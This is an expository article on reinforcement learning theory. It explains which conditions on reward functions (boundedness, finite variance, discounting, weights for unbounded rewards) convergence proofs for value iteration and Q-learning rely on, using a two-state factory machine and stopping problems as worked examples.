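# Reward functions in reinforcement learning theory: what fails when rewards are unbounded, sparse or misspecified

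## Reward functions and the conditions theorems place on them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, set by a rule called the reward function, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Theorists have proved that some algorithms eventually find the best possible behaviour, and that others lose only a limited amount of reward while learning it. Nearly all of these theorems require the reward function to meet some condition, which authors tend to state only briefly, in a line or a footnote.

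### A machine with two states

The theorems usually assume a Markov decision process (MDP), which models sequential choice using states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and, in most cases, a discount factor. In a small example, a factory machine is either working or broken on any given day. When it is working, the operator can run it at full speed, which earns a reward of 1 but leaves it broken the next day with probability one half, or run it gently, which earns 0.8 and keeps it working. A broken machine earns 0 and works again the next day, whatever the operator does.

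A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state; "always full speed" and "always gentle" are two of them. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, with each reward shrunk according to its delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and is below 1 when the run never ends. If γ = 0.9 and a full-speed machine works for two days, breaks on the third and works on the fourth, those four days contribute 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 = 2.629 to the return. The return varies by chance from run to run, so the value of a policy is its expected return from a given starting state.

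If V is the value of "always full speed" when the machine is working, a broken machine is worth 0.9V, since it earns nothing today and works tomorrow. This gives V = 1 + 0.9(½V + ½ · 0.9V), so V ≈ 6.9. For "always gentle", V = 0.8 + 0.9V, so V = 8, which is about 1.1 higher. With γ = 0.2, full speed is better, at 1.14 against 1.00, because the next day's lost earnings hardly count. The discount factor is therefore part of the task specification, and it can be wrong like any other part. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, the discounted objective may not capture the real decision problem, and its appeal is partly its simple mathematics.

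Regret measures how much value an agent loses while it learns. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define it over a series of fixed-length episodes as the sum of the gaps between the best achievable value and the value of the policy the agent used in each episode. The same sum works with discounted values. An operator who starts with a working machine twenty times, runs it at full speed each time and then switches to gentle running has a regret of about 22, which stops growing after the switch. For a single fixed policy, regret means its shortfall from the best policy, which is 1.1 for full-speed running.

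*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead computes a policy's value from its occupancy measure throughout. This measure gives the number of visits the policy is expected to make to each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that pair and adding the results gives the value. Gentle running makes 10 discounted visits with a reward of 0.8, so its value is 8. Full speed makes 6.9 visits with a reward of 1 and 3.1 visits, to the broken state, with a reward of 0, so its value is 6.9. The counts always total 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here, so no policy's value can exceed ten times the largest reward, and many proofs need this bound.

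### How authors state the assumption

*On Some Geometric Behavior of Value Iteration on the Orthant* (Lee, 2023) studies value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best policy by repeating a one-step update. The paper's Assumption 1 is that no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, and Lee comments that the unit bound is "just for simplicity of analysis". The next result bounds values by 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. In a footnote to *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) say they assume bounded rewards "only to convey the key ideas in their simplest form".

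The assumption is easier to miss in other works. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in the definition of the MDP, so later theorems don't need to state it. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists it under "Implicit Assumptions".

Authors also disagree about how much boundedness matters. Chen and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality", which suggests that the bound is only a convention. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), another thesis, describes boundedness as typically necessary for any meaningful performance guarantee. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different conditions in mind.

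### What "well-behaved" bundles together

Theorists sometimes require "well-behaved" rewards instead, a label that is even less precise. In the University of Alberta notes, a random reward is well-behaved if its expected value, given everything that has happened so far, depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward can still have infinite variance. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word for a return whose probability density is continuous and has an upper limit. Theorists use such labels for at least six separate conditions.

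| Condition | How the machine could break it | Where theorems put it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward has a finite bound | Pay rises with the stock in a warehouse that has no size limit | Stated |
| The agent knows the range of rewards | Pay comes in an unfamiliar currency | Stated, usually by fixing the range at 0 to 1 |
| Noise in the reward is light-tailed | Rare, enormous bonuses dominate the average | Stated, or implied by a bound on every observed reward |
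| The signal comes often enough to learn from | Pay arrives only on the twentieth gentle day in a row, with the count on display | Silent |
| Reward depends only on the current state and action | Pay depends on last month's output, which the state does not record | Part of the definition of an MDP |
| Reward agrees with what the designer wants | The meter counts faulty parts as good ones | Silent |

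Conditions on expected reward are easy to confuse with conditions on noise. Chen and colleagues separate them for the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with a single state in which the agent chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. They keep each average between 0 and 1 but add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every reward. The observed rewards are then unbounded, but the theorem still holds because Gaussian noise makes extreme rewards rare enough. A bound on every observed reward satisfies both conditions at once, which is probably why authors like it, but it is stronger than they need. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists boundedness among its "regularity conditions" and then says that rewards with sub-Gaussian tails (thinning out at least as fast as a bell curve) or sub-exponential tails (at least as fast as an exponential) would also work. Maity and Mitra later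 require only finite second moments, meaning a finite mean and variance. Expected rewards are still bounded in their finite MDP, so they drop only the bound on single observations. The verdict in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* is therefore too strong as a claim about single observations, though it is more defensible as a claim about expected rewards.

*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) requires, in a footnote, that rewards lie in a *known* bounded interval, which is a stronger condition than boundedness alone. Dai's agent does not initially know the transition probabilities or the average rewards, but it does know the maximum reward. UCB-VI, an exploration algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse at length, needs a known range to set its initial estimates. It first estimates the value of every action as the highest total reward the range permits,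 and caps all later estimates at that total. The high initial estimates lead the agent to explore places it has not tried.

Dependence on the current state and action alone is the Markov property, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the defining restriction of the model. Enlarging the state can often restore this property. For example, if the machine's reward depends on last month's output, the state can include that output, though this creates many more states to learn about. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists the axioms a designer's preferences must satisfy for a reward of this form to represent them.

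Theorems place no condition on how often the agent receives a nonzero reward. Dai notes that Q-learning, the classic algorithm for estimating the values of actions from experience, needs data in which every state-action pair recurs infinitely often, but this condition doesn't depend on the rewards. A reward of 0 everywhere except for a single 1 meets the stated criteria as well as any reward can, because it is bounded, its range is known and it has no noise. Chen and colleagues point out that the early convergence results let the number of samples go to infinity while holding the size of the problem fixed, so they give little guidance on how much data an agent needs.

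Agreement with the designer's wishes is absent for a deeper reason, which is that a standard convergence or regret theorem contains only one reward function. Value is visits multiplied by that reward, and regret compares two such values, so the theorem has no other reward to compare it with. Agreement becomes a question only when a second reward function is added. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) adds one for language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. It posits a true reward and an estimated one and assumes that both are bounded. This does not make them similar, and the paper has to add a separate assumption that the estimation error is finite.

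### Where the bound does real work

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and no noise in the rewards, a bound comes free. The reward function is a finite list of numbers, and a finite list has a largest entry. Rescaling the list is harmless too, in one sense. Suppose the rewards lie between a and b, and replace each reward r by (r − a)/(b − a). Every policy's value then changes from V to

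$$\frac{V - a/(1-\gamma)}{b - a}.$$

The shift and the scale are the same for all policies, so the policies keep the same ranking. The same reasoning applies to language models, at least formally. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* observes that a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many outputs, so some output has the highest reward.

This argument fails with infinitely many states, since each reward can be finite while the set of rewards has no upper bound. It also fails when rewards are noisy, because even the two-state machine could give random rewards with no upper bound.

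The third case is less obvious because rewards are bounded, but the bound is very large. If the machine also has one disastrous state with a reward of −10,000, scaling all rewards to between 0 and 1 shrinks the daily difference between full speed and gentle running from 0.2 to 0.00002. Chen and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee in which the number of episodes grows with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in value on the normalised scale. Keeping the same accuracy in the original units means shrinking ε by a factor of about 10,000, which multiplies the number of episodes by about a hundred million. An agent on a particular machine may do far better than the worst case. Scaling rewards this way "without loss of generality" does preserve the ranking of policies, but the phrase can badly mislead readers about how many episodes are needed to find the best one.

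### Three ways for a guarantee to fail

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that when rewards are unbounded, the discounted sum may diverge, and it is then no longer straightforward to define an optimal action. For example, if a positive reward doubles at every step and γ = 0.9, each term of the return is 1.8 times the one before, so the sum diverges. Two policies whose rewards grow this way both have infinite value, even if one earns twice as much as the other at every step. The contraction argument behind most convergence proofs does not apply here, because it works by shrinking finite gaps between values.

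Sparse rewards leave the guarantee of convergence in the limit intact, but convergence can be too slow to be useful. A sparse reward is zero, or constant, for almost everything an untrained agent does. Suppose a machine gives a reward only when its operator has run it gently for twenty days in a row. An operator who chooses at random each day whether to run it gently succeeds in about one in a million twenty-day attempts, and until the first success, good and bad actions receive the same reward.

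When the reward is misspecified, convergence theorems guarantee optimal behaviour only for the wrong reward. Maity and Mitra, for example, prove that when rewards are randomly corrupted, Q-learning converges to the optimum of the corrupted reward. Suppose the designer of the original machine wants gentle running to count for 0.8 (the true reward) but types 0.6 by mistake (the proxy reward, on which the agent trains). Under the proxy, gentle running is worth 6 and full speed 6.9, so the agent learns to run at full speed. Every convergence theorem holds, and the agent's measured shortfall falls to zero, but under the true reward it gets 6.9 when it could have had 8. If the designer had typed 0.7 instead, the error would have done no harm, because gentle running would be worth 7.0 under the proxy and the agent would still choose it. The learning curve would look healthy in both cases because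 it tracks only the proxy.

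## How bounded rewards make value iteration and Q-learning converge

Convergence proofs use the bound on rewards mainly to get a bound on values. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, a geometric series limits the size of the return:

$$|G| \le R_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The sum S in brackets satisfies S = 1 + γS, so S = 1/(1−γ). A policy's value is an average of returns, so it has the same limit. At γ = 0.9 the limit is ten times the reward bound, as we found by counting discounted visits, and at γ = 0.99 it is a hundred times the bound. When only the expected rewards are bounded, the return from a single run can exceed the limit, but a policy's value cannot.

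### Why value iteration converges

Value iteration starts from any table of values, with one number per state, and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator T:

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. For each state, the operator computes the expected reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state under each action, and takes the maximum. The only bounded table it leaves unchanged, its fixed point, is V*, the table of best achievable values.

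For the two-state machine with γ = 0.9, V* is 8 for the working state and 7.2 for the broken one. Starting from zero, the estimates for the working state are 0, 1, 1.7 and 2.33, and those for the broken state are 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.53. The larger of the two errors falls from 8 to 7.2, then to 6.3 and 5.67, so each update reduces it by at least a tenth.

A short proof shows that this always happens. Take any two tables V and W, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. In state s, let a be the action that attains the maximum for V. The same action is available when the operator updates W, where it may not be the best one, so (TW)(s) is at least r(s,a) plus the discounted average of W. Subtracting gives

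$$(TV)(s) - (TW)(s) \le \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V(s') - W(s')\big] \le \gamma D.$$

Swapping V and W gives the same limit in the other direction, so the largest gap after the update is at most γD. An operator that shrinks every gap by a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. The reward r(s,a) appears in both updates and cancels, so the factor γ does not depend on the rewards. Lee could therefore set the bound on rewards at 1 for simplicity without changing the rate of convergence.

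Bounded rewards let us apply Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that repeating a contraction leads to a unique fixed point. The theorem requires the contraction to map a suitable space into itself, and all gaps within that space must be finite. Bounded tables form such a space. If no entry of V exceeds B in size, no entry of TV exceeds R_max + γB, so the operator turns bounded tables into bounded tables. Starting from zero, the first update moves the table by at most R_max, the next by at most γR_max, and so on, so the total movement is at most R_max/(1−γ). There is only one bounded fixed point, because the gap D between any two must satisfy D ≤ γD and is therefore zero.

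Suppose there are infinitely many states and state n gives a reward of n. The first update from zero changes the value of state n by n, so the changes across the table have no upper bound. The contraction inequality still holds in a sense, but both sides are infinite, so it doesn't show that the updates converge. For some of these problems, a weighted norm can fix this by measuring each gap relative to a bound that grows with n.

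### What large rewards cost a planner

Consider a process with a single state that pays 1 per step. With γ = 0.9 its value is 10, and value iteration from zero gives 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. The error after k updates is 10 × 0.9^k, which first falls below 0.01 at the 66th update. If the state pays 1,000 instead, its value is 10,000, and the same accuracy takes 132 updates. For any problem, a table that starts at zero is within ε of V* once

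$$k \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(R_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The reward scale appears only inside a logarithm, so each thousandfold increase adds about 66 updates. The disastrous state with a reward of −10,000 adds only about 87. A learner might need many samples to estimate the effect of that state, but the planner is given the rewards and transition probabilities and needs no samples. A longer horizon requires more updates. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, reaching the same accuracy takes 917 updates.

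Planning can often stop much earlier if only the right action is needed. In the two-state machine, the table after one update already ranks gentle running above full speed, 1.7 to 1.45, although the value of the working state is still 7 below its limit.

### Q-learning as noisy value iteration

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot compute the average inside the Bellman operator. Q-learning replaces it with a single observed outcome. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates one entry:

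$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big].$$

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target in square brackets. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that running at full speed earns a reward of 1, and that the best estimates in the working and broken states are 7 and 5. If the machine breaks, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and if it keeps working the target is 7.3. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average target is 6.4, which is the value a Bellman update would give from the same table. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) based their proof on this fact in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. The two values match because Q-learning stores values for actions, which puts the maximum inside the average, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the update. In the update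 for V the maximum is outside the average, so an estimate from single samples would generally be biased.

Q-learning is therefore value iteration with noise, and the noise has to average out. The standard conditions on the step sizes, where α_i is the step size at the i-th visit to a given state-action pair, are

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

If the sum of the steps is finite, the initial guess never fully drops out of the estimate. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it keeps a weight of one half. If the steps stay constant, the effect of the initial guess fades, but noise keeps moving the estimate. With a constant step of 0.1 and independent rewards in a one-step problem, the estimate's standard deviation settles at about 23% of that of a single reward. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, and in that one-step problem they make the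 estimate equal to the average of the rewards so far.

The infinite sum is also why Q-learning needs every state-action pair to recur infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, concede that this condition may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. An agent that stops trying an action after a few unlucky outcomes may never correct its estimate of that action's value.

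*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) combines these ingredients in a proof that follows the contraction argument. Suppose that, after some time, every estimate stays within D of its correct value. By the contraction property, the average target is then within γD of the correct value, so without noise the estimates would move to within about γD of their correct values. Tsitsiklis tracks the effect of the noise separately, as a weighted running average that tends to zero. Once that average is small enough, every estimate eventually stays within a smaller distance, such as 0.95D when γ = 0.9. Repeating the argument from each smaller distance shows that the error tends to zero.

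The argument starts from some finite D, whose existence has to be proved. Part of the noise comes from the random next state, and its size depends on the entries in the table, so large estimates could produce large noise, which could produce larger estimates. Tsitsiklis rules this out in a separate theorem by dividing the noise by the magnitude of the table's entries and showing that the scaled noise still averages out.

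### From bounded rewards to finite variance

To prove that Q-learning converges, Watkins and Dayan assume that every observed reward lies within a fixed bound. They imagine writing each experience on a card and stacking the cards in a deck, with the initial estimates on the bottom card. A player who chooses action a in state s searches down from the top for cards that record that state and action, and accepts each match with a probability equal to its step size. The player then collects the reward on the accepted card and continues with the cards below it. Watkins and Dayan show that the optimal values of this game equal the estimates that Q-learning computes from the same experiences. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real process, so its optimal values approach the correct ones.

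Watkins and Dayan use the bound on rewards in two main places in this argument. First, it limits how much a value changes when the game is cut off after m moves. The change is at most γ^m R_max/(1−γ), which becomes negligible as m grows. Second, it lets them apply a standard theorem about averages of bounded random variables to show that the average rewards in the card game approach the true expected rewards.

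Jaakkola et al. and Tsitsiklis require observed rewards to have finite variance instead of being bounded. (They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The variance of the noise may even grow with the square of the largest entry in the table. If Gaussian noise were added to the machine's rewards, the 1992 theorem would no longer apply, but both later ones would. Expected rewards in a finite MDP are bounded anyway, so the weaker condition only allows more kinds of noise. Tsitsiklis also lets the agent choose its next action based on past experience, which the 1992 card-game proof implicitly excludes.

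Convergence proofs still usually assume finite variance. The proof in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, assumes noise with a bounded second moment. Some recent work does not state a condition on rewards because the setting already guarantees it. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers finite MDPs with a fixed table of rewards, so it needs no separate assumption that rewards are bounded. Zhang expects that existing results for infinite MDPs may need additional assumptions when checked at this level of detail.

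### When the variance is infinite

Some random rewards have a finite mean but infinite variance. They are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. To see where the usual proof breaks down, let w_k be the noise in the k-th update and let M_n = α₁w₁ + … + α_n w_n be the total push it has given the estimate. The noise has mean zero given everything that came before, so the cross terms vanish and

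$$\mathbb{E}[M_n^2] = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k^2\, \mathbb{E}[w_k^2].$$

If every E[w_k²] is at most σ², the right-hand side is at most σ² times the sum of the squared step sizes, which is finite. By Doob's martingale convergence theorem, M_n then converges to a finite limit, so the noise still to come can't move the estimate far. Bravo and Cominetti (2022) use this step in *Stochastic Fixed-Point Iterations for Nonexpansive Maps*. If the variance is infinite, every term on the right is infinite, so the sum is infinite for any positive step sizes.

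The algorithm may still work even though the proof fails. In a problem with one state, one action and γ = 0, Q-learning with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on computes the average of the observed rewards. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean, their average converges to that mean by the strong law of large numbers, even if their variance is infinite. In that case the average also has infinite variance after any finite number of samples, so an argument based on expected squared error cannot establish the convergence.

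Krasulina proved convergence without finite variance for one-dimensional problems in 1969, the first such result according to *Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Infinite Noise Variance* (2021). A much broader theorem comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*. They assume only that the average of |w|^p is bounded for some power p above 1, and replace the condition on squared steps with

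$$\sum_k \alpha_k^p < \infty.$$

For step sizes that fall as 1/k^ξ, this means ξ must be greater than 1/p and at most 1. The theorem covers contractions in any norm, so it applies to a version of Q-learning that updates every state-action pair at each step from fresh samples. It does not cover an agent that learns along a single path through the states, because the noise then depends on where the agent has been.

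The algorithm itself can fail when the step sizes shrink more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues construct noise that is usually zero but occasionally takes a value proportional to k^ξ, with probability proportional to 1/k^(ξp). Multiplied by the step size, each of these shocks moves the estimate by about the same amount, no matter how late it occurs. If ξp is 1 or less, the probabilities sum to infinity, so the shocks never stop and the estimate never settles. For p = 1.6, the threshold is ξ = 0.625. Steps of 1/k^0.6 therefore fail to converge with this noise, even though they satisfy the classical conditions because their squares have a finite sum. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated a small control system with p = 1.6, the estimates converged for ξ above 0.625 and kept making large jumps for ξ below it.

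Ordinary heavy-tailed rewards can have the same effect, even though their noise doesn't change over time to match the step sizes, as it does in that construction. If the probability that a reward exceeds x falls as 1/x^1.5 and the step sizes are 1/k^0.6, the chance of a shock above a fixed size at step k falls only as 1/k^0.9, and these chances also add up to infinity. Steps of 1/k avoid the problem.

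Convergence can still be slow when the noise has infinite variance. For independent noise of this kind, *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) bounds the average of |error|^p after k updates by a constant times 1/k^(p−1). Taking the p-th root gives a typical error of about 1/k^(1/3) when p = 1.5, so cutting the guaranteed error by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many updates. With finite variance, the usual factor is a hundred.

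If the reward distribution has no mean either, the value is undefined, so the algorithm has nothing to converge to, whatever step sizes it uses. One example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Averages of draws from it are exactly as spread out as single draws.

### Without discounting

When γ = 1, even bounded rewards can add up to infinity. For the single state with a reward of 1 per step, the iterates are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The bound R_max/(1−γ) becomes infinite, and we can conclude from the contraction proof only that gaps between tables do not grow.

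If a task is certain to end, termination can replace discounting. Watkins and Dayan assume that the process eventually reaches a goal state and stops, whatever the agent does. If the chance of stopping within any u steps is at least p, the same geometric series, with 1−p in place of γ, bounds the value by uR_max/p. For example, if a task has at least a one-in-four chance of ending within any ten steps, its values are at most 40R_max.

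Tsitsiklis weakens this assumption for problems such as route planning, where a bad policy can drive in circles forever. At least one policy must be certain to reach the goal, and every policy that might not reach it must have infinite expected cost from some starting state. The proof also requires the estimates to stay bounded, which they do if no cost or initial estimate is negative. A loop with a positive total reward would break the condition on policies, because circling it forever would earn infinite reward.

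For tasks that never end, theorists usually replace the total reward with the long-run average reward per step, called the gain. Gentle running has a gain of 0.8, while full-speed running has a gain of 2/3 because the machine works two days in three. Besides bounded rewards, average-reward theory makes assumptions about which states can reach which others. In a unichain MDP, every fixed choice of actions eventually confines the agent to a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. In a weakly communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it leaves for good under every policy. Either assumption makes the best gain the same from every starting state. Without one, the best gain can depend on where the agent starts, as with two unconnected rooms where one gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0.

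Value iteration at γ = 1 still contains the right answer, although its tables grow forever. For the machine, the working state's entry runs 1, 1.8, 2.6, 3.4. Dividing by the number of updates gives 1, 0.9, 0.867, 0.85, which approaches the gain of 0.8. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, restate the classical guarantee for this average. Its error after k updates is at most

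$$\frac{2}{k}\,\|V^0 - h^*\|_\infty,$$

where V⁰ is the starting table and h* records how far ahead or behind each state puts the agent. The broken state, for example, is 0.8 behind the working one. Lee and Ryu prove that methods of this type cannot improve on the 1/k rate in the worst case. The guarantee is also much more sensitive to reward scale than the discounted one. Multiplying all rewards by a thousand multiplies h* by a thousand, and from a zero start the bound then requires a thousand times as many updates instead of 66 more.

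A good estimate of the gain doesn't guarantee a good policy, so Lee and Ryu also study how much each entry grows per update, which should approach the gain. In ordinary value iteration, this growth can fail to converge. For example, if states A and B lead to each other and give rewards of 1 and 0, the gain is 0.5, but the entry for A grows by 1, then 0, then 1 again. Mixing each new table with the starting one, in proportions that change over time, fixes this. For weakly communicating MDPs, the error in growth then falls at a rate of 1/k, within a factor of 8 of the best possible.

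Another result from the same year is more optimistic. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, measure error by its span, the difference between its largest and smallest entries, which ignores any amount added equally to all states. They prove that ordinary value iteration converges geometrically in span even at γ = 1, provided that the optimal policy is unique and unichain. (It must also not cycle with a fixed period, since in the loop of A and B the difference between the two entries alternates between 1 and 0 forever.)

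The machine example shows how this is compatible with Lee and Ryu's lower bound. Its estimated gain is 0.8 + 0.2/k, which improves only at the 1/k rate, but from the second update onwards the working state's value is exactly 0.8 higher than the broken state's. The best action depends on differences in value between states, so span is often the more useful measure for planning. The guaranteed rate can still be very slow, because the error shrinks by a fixed factor only once every n² updates, where n is the number of states. With 100 states and a factor of one half, halving the error could take 10,000 updates. In Mustafin and colleagues' examples, including a random MDP with ten states, convergence was much faster than the older theory suggested.

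Q-learning also has average-reward versions, which typically subtract a reference value at each update to stop the table from drifting upwards. *Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost* (Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar, 2001) gave the first rigorous convergence analysis. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2024) extended the guarantee to weakly communicating problems and more general noise. Losing the contraction also increases the number of samples needed. For general operators that are only guaranteed not to increase the distance between points, with noise of bounded variance, Bravo and Cominetti's best error bound falls roughly as 1/n^(1/6) in the number of updates n, so halving it takes about 64 times as many updates.

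## Rewards that grow without limit across states

When rewards grow without limit across infinitely many states, the usual contraction proof fails, but an optimal policy may still exist. Whether one does depends on how fast the rewards grow compared with how fast discounting shrinks them.

A stopping problem with one state for each whole number n shows this. The agent starts in state 0. In state n, it can stop the run and earn r(n), or continue to state n+1 and earn nothing for that step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a plan to stop in state n is worth 0.9^n · r(n) from the start. The table gives this value for three reward functions with no upper bound.

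| Reward r(n) for stopping | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.9 | 2.95 | 3.49 | 2.43 | 0.26 |
| 2^n | 1.8 | 18.9 | 357 | 127,000 | 5.8 trillion |
| 0.9^(−n) · n/(n+1) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

### When a best policy exists

With r(n) = n, waiting one more step is better than stopping when 0.9(n+1) > n, which holds up to state 8. The two options tie in state 9, so the best plan stops in state 9 or 10 and is worth about 3.49. The unbounded rewards cause no problem here, and value iteration starting from zero computes every value exactly after ten updates.

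With r(n) = 2^n, stopping in state n is worth 1.8^n, so the optimal value is infinite. Any plan to stop in a particular state has a finite value, and a plan to stop one state later beats it. Random policies can even have infinite value. If the agent stops with probability 1/3 in each state, its expected return is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \tfrac13 \left(\tfrac23\right)^n 1.8^n = \tfrac13 \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 1.2^n = \infty,$$

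although the reward is finite whenever it stops. Stopping with probability 1/4 also has infinite value, so expected return can't rank the two. This is a form of the St Petersburg paradox, a game of chance with finite payouts whose average is infinite.

In the third problem, the growth of the reward almost exactly cancels the discount, so stopping in state n is worth n/(n+1), measured from the start. The optimal value is 1, because the agent can get arbitrarily close to 1 by stopping later, but no policy attains it. For example, stopping in state 99 is worth 0.99, and stopping in state 100 is worth slightly more. Choosing at random when to stop doesn't help, since an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

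A policy that is greedy for the optimal values, meaning that it always chooses an action with the highest value according to them, never stops and so earns zero. The optimal value of state n is 0.9^(−n). Stopping there earns only a fraction n/(n+1) of this, while continuing leads to a state whose discounted value is 0.9 · 0.9^(−(n+1)) = 0.9^(−n), the full amount. By contrast, in a finite discounted MDP, a policy that is greedy for the optimal values is always optimal. When value iteration starts from zero, the greedy policy for each table from the first update onward also never stops. An agent can avoid this by planning for k steps and using, at each step, the table for the number of steps remaining. It then stops in state k−1 and earns (k−1)/k.

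The Bellman operator also has more than one fixed point in this problem, because it leaves every table with entries C · 0.9^(−n) unchanged when C is at least 1. With C = 5, each entry equals the discounted value of the next, but no policy can earn 5.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an undiscounted version in which the agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at time t, so waiting one more step is always better. These rewards never exceed 1, which shows that an optimal policy can fail to exist even when rewards are bounded. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee an optimal policy by requiring the utility of a history to be continuous. This means that, for any chosen error, a long enough initial part of the history must determine its utility to within that error. Endless waiting breaks this requirement because its utility is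 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still earn almost 1. The stopping problem with r(n) = n meets the requirement because late rewards are worth almost nothing after discounting.

### Weights that restore the contraction

To repair the convergence proof, theorists measure errors relative to a weight w(s), a positive number for each state that grows with the rewards. The weighted distance between two tables V and W is the largest value of |V(s) − W(s)|/w(s), so an error of 10 in a state with weight 1,000 counts as 0.01. The weight has to satisfy

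$$|r(s,a)| \le M\,w(s), \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') \le \kappa\, w(s), \qquad \gamma\kappa < 1.$$

Rewards can then be at most a fixed multiple M of the weight, and the expected weight can grow by at most a factor κ per step. Under these conditions, the contraction proof for bounded rewards still works. If V and W are a weighted distance D apart, their entries for the next state s′ differ by at most D·w(s′). This bound averages to at most κD·w(s), so after one update the weighted distance is at most γκD. The limit on rewards keeps every updated table at a finite weighted distance from zero.

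For r(n) = n, the weight n + 10 works. Its largest proportional increase is from 10 in state 0 to 11 in state 1, so κ = 1.1 and γκ = 0.99. The weight also rules out false fixed points such as 5 · 0.9^(−n), which exist in this problem too, because they grow much faster than the weight.

No weight works for r(n) = 2^n. A weight that grows by at most a factor κ per step can grow as fast as the rewards only if κ is at least 2, which makes γκ at least 1.8. In the third problem, the rewards grow almost exactly like 0.9^(−n), so the best possible κ is 1/0.9 and γκ is exactly 1. Updates are no longer guaranteed to shrink the distance between tables, so several fixed points can exist. Value iteration from zero still converges to the optimal values, with a weighted error of 1/k after k updates, but no optimal policy exists.

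Early work on unbounded rewards was often motivated by queues and inventories. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, bounded the expected change in reward from one step to the next instead of the reward itself. For example, suppose a warehouse's daily reward equals its stock, which changes by at most one unit a day. The expected reward t days from now is within t of today's reward, so at γ = 0.9 the value of every policy is within 90 of ten times today's reward. Harrison proved that problems with bounded expected changes have a stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) within any chosen ε of the optimum, and an exactly optimal one if there are finitely many actions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The stopping problem with r(n) = n does not satisfy it, because an agent that earns 0 for continuing can earn n+1 on the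 next step.

*Semi-Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rewards* (Lippman, 1973) treats queue-like problems in which the state n can rise by at most a fixed amount per step and the reward grows no faster than a polynomial in n. *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (Lippman, 1975) allows jumps to any state and rewards that grow faster than a polynomial, as long as a weighted moment of the next state is bounded. Under these conditions, several updates together shrink the weighted distance between value functions, though a single update may not.

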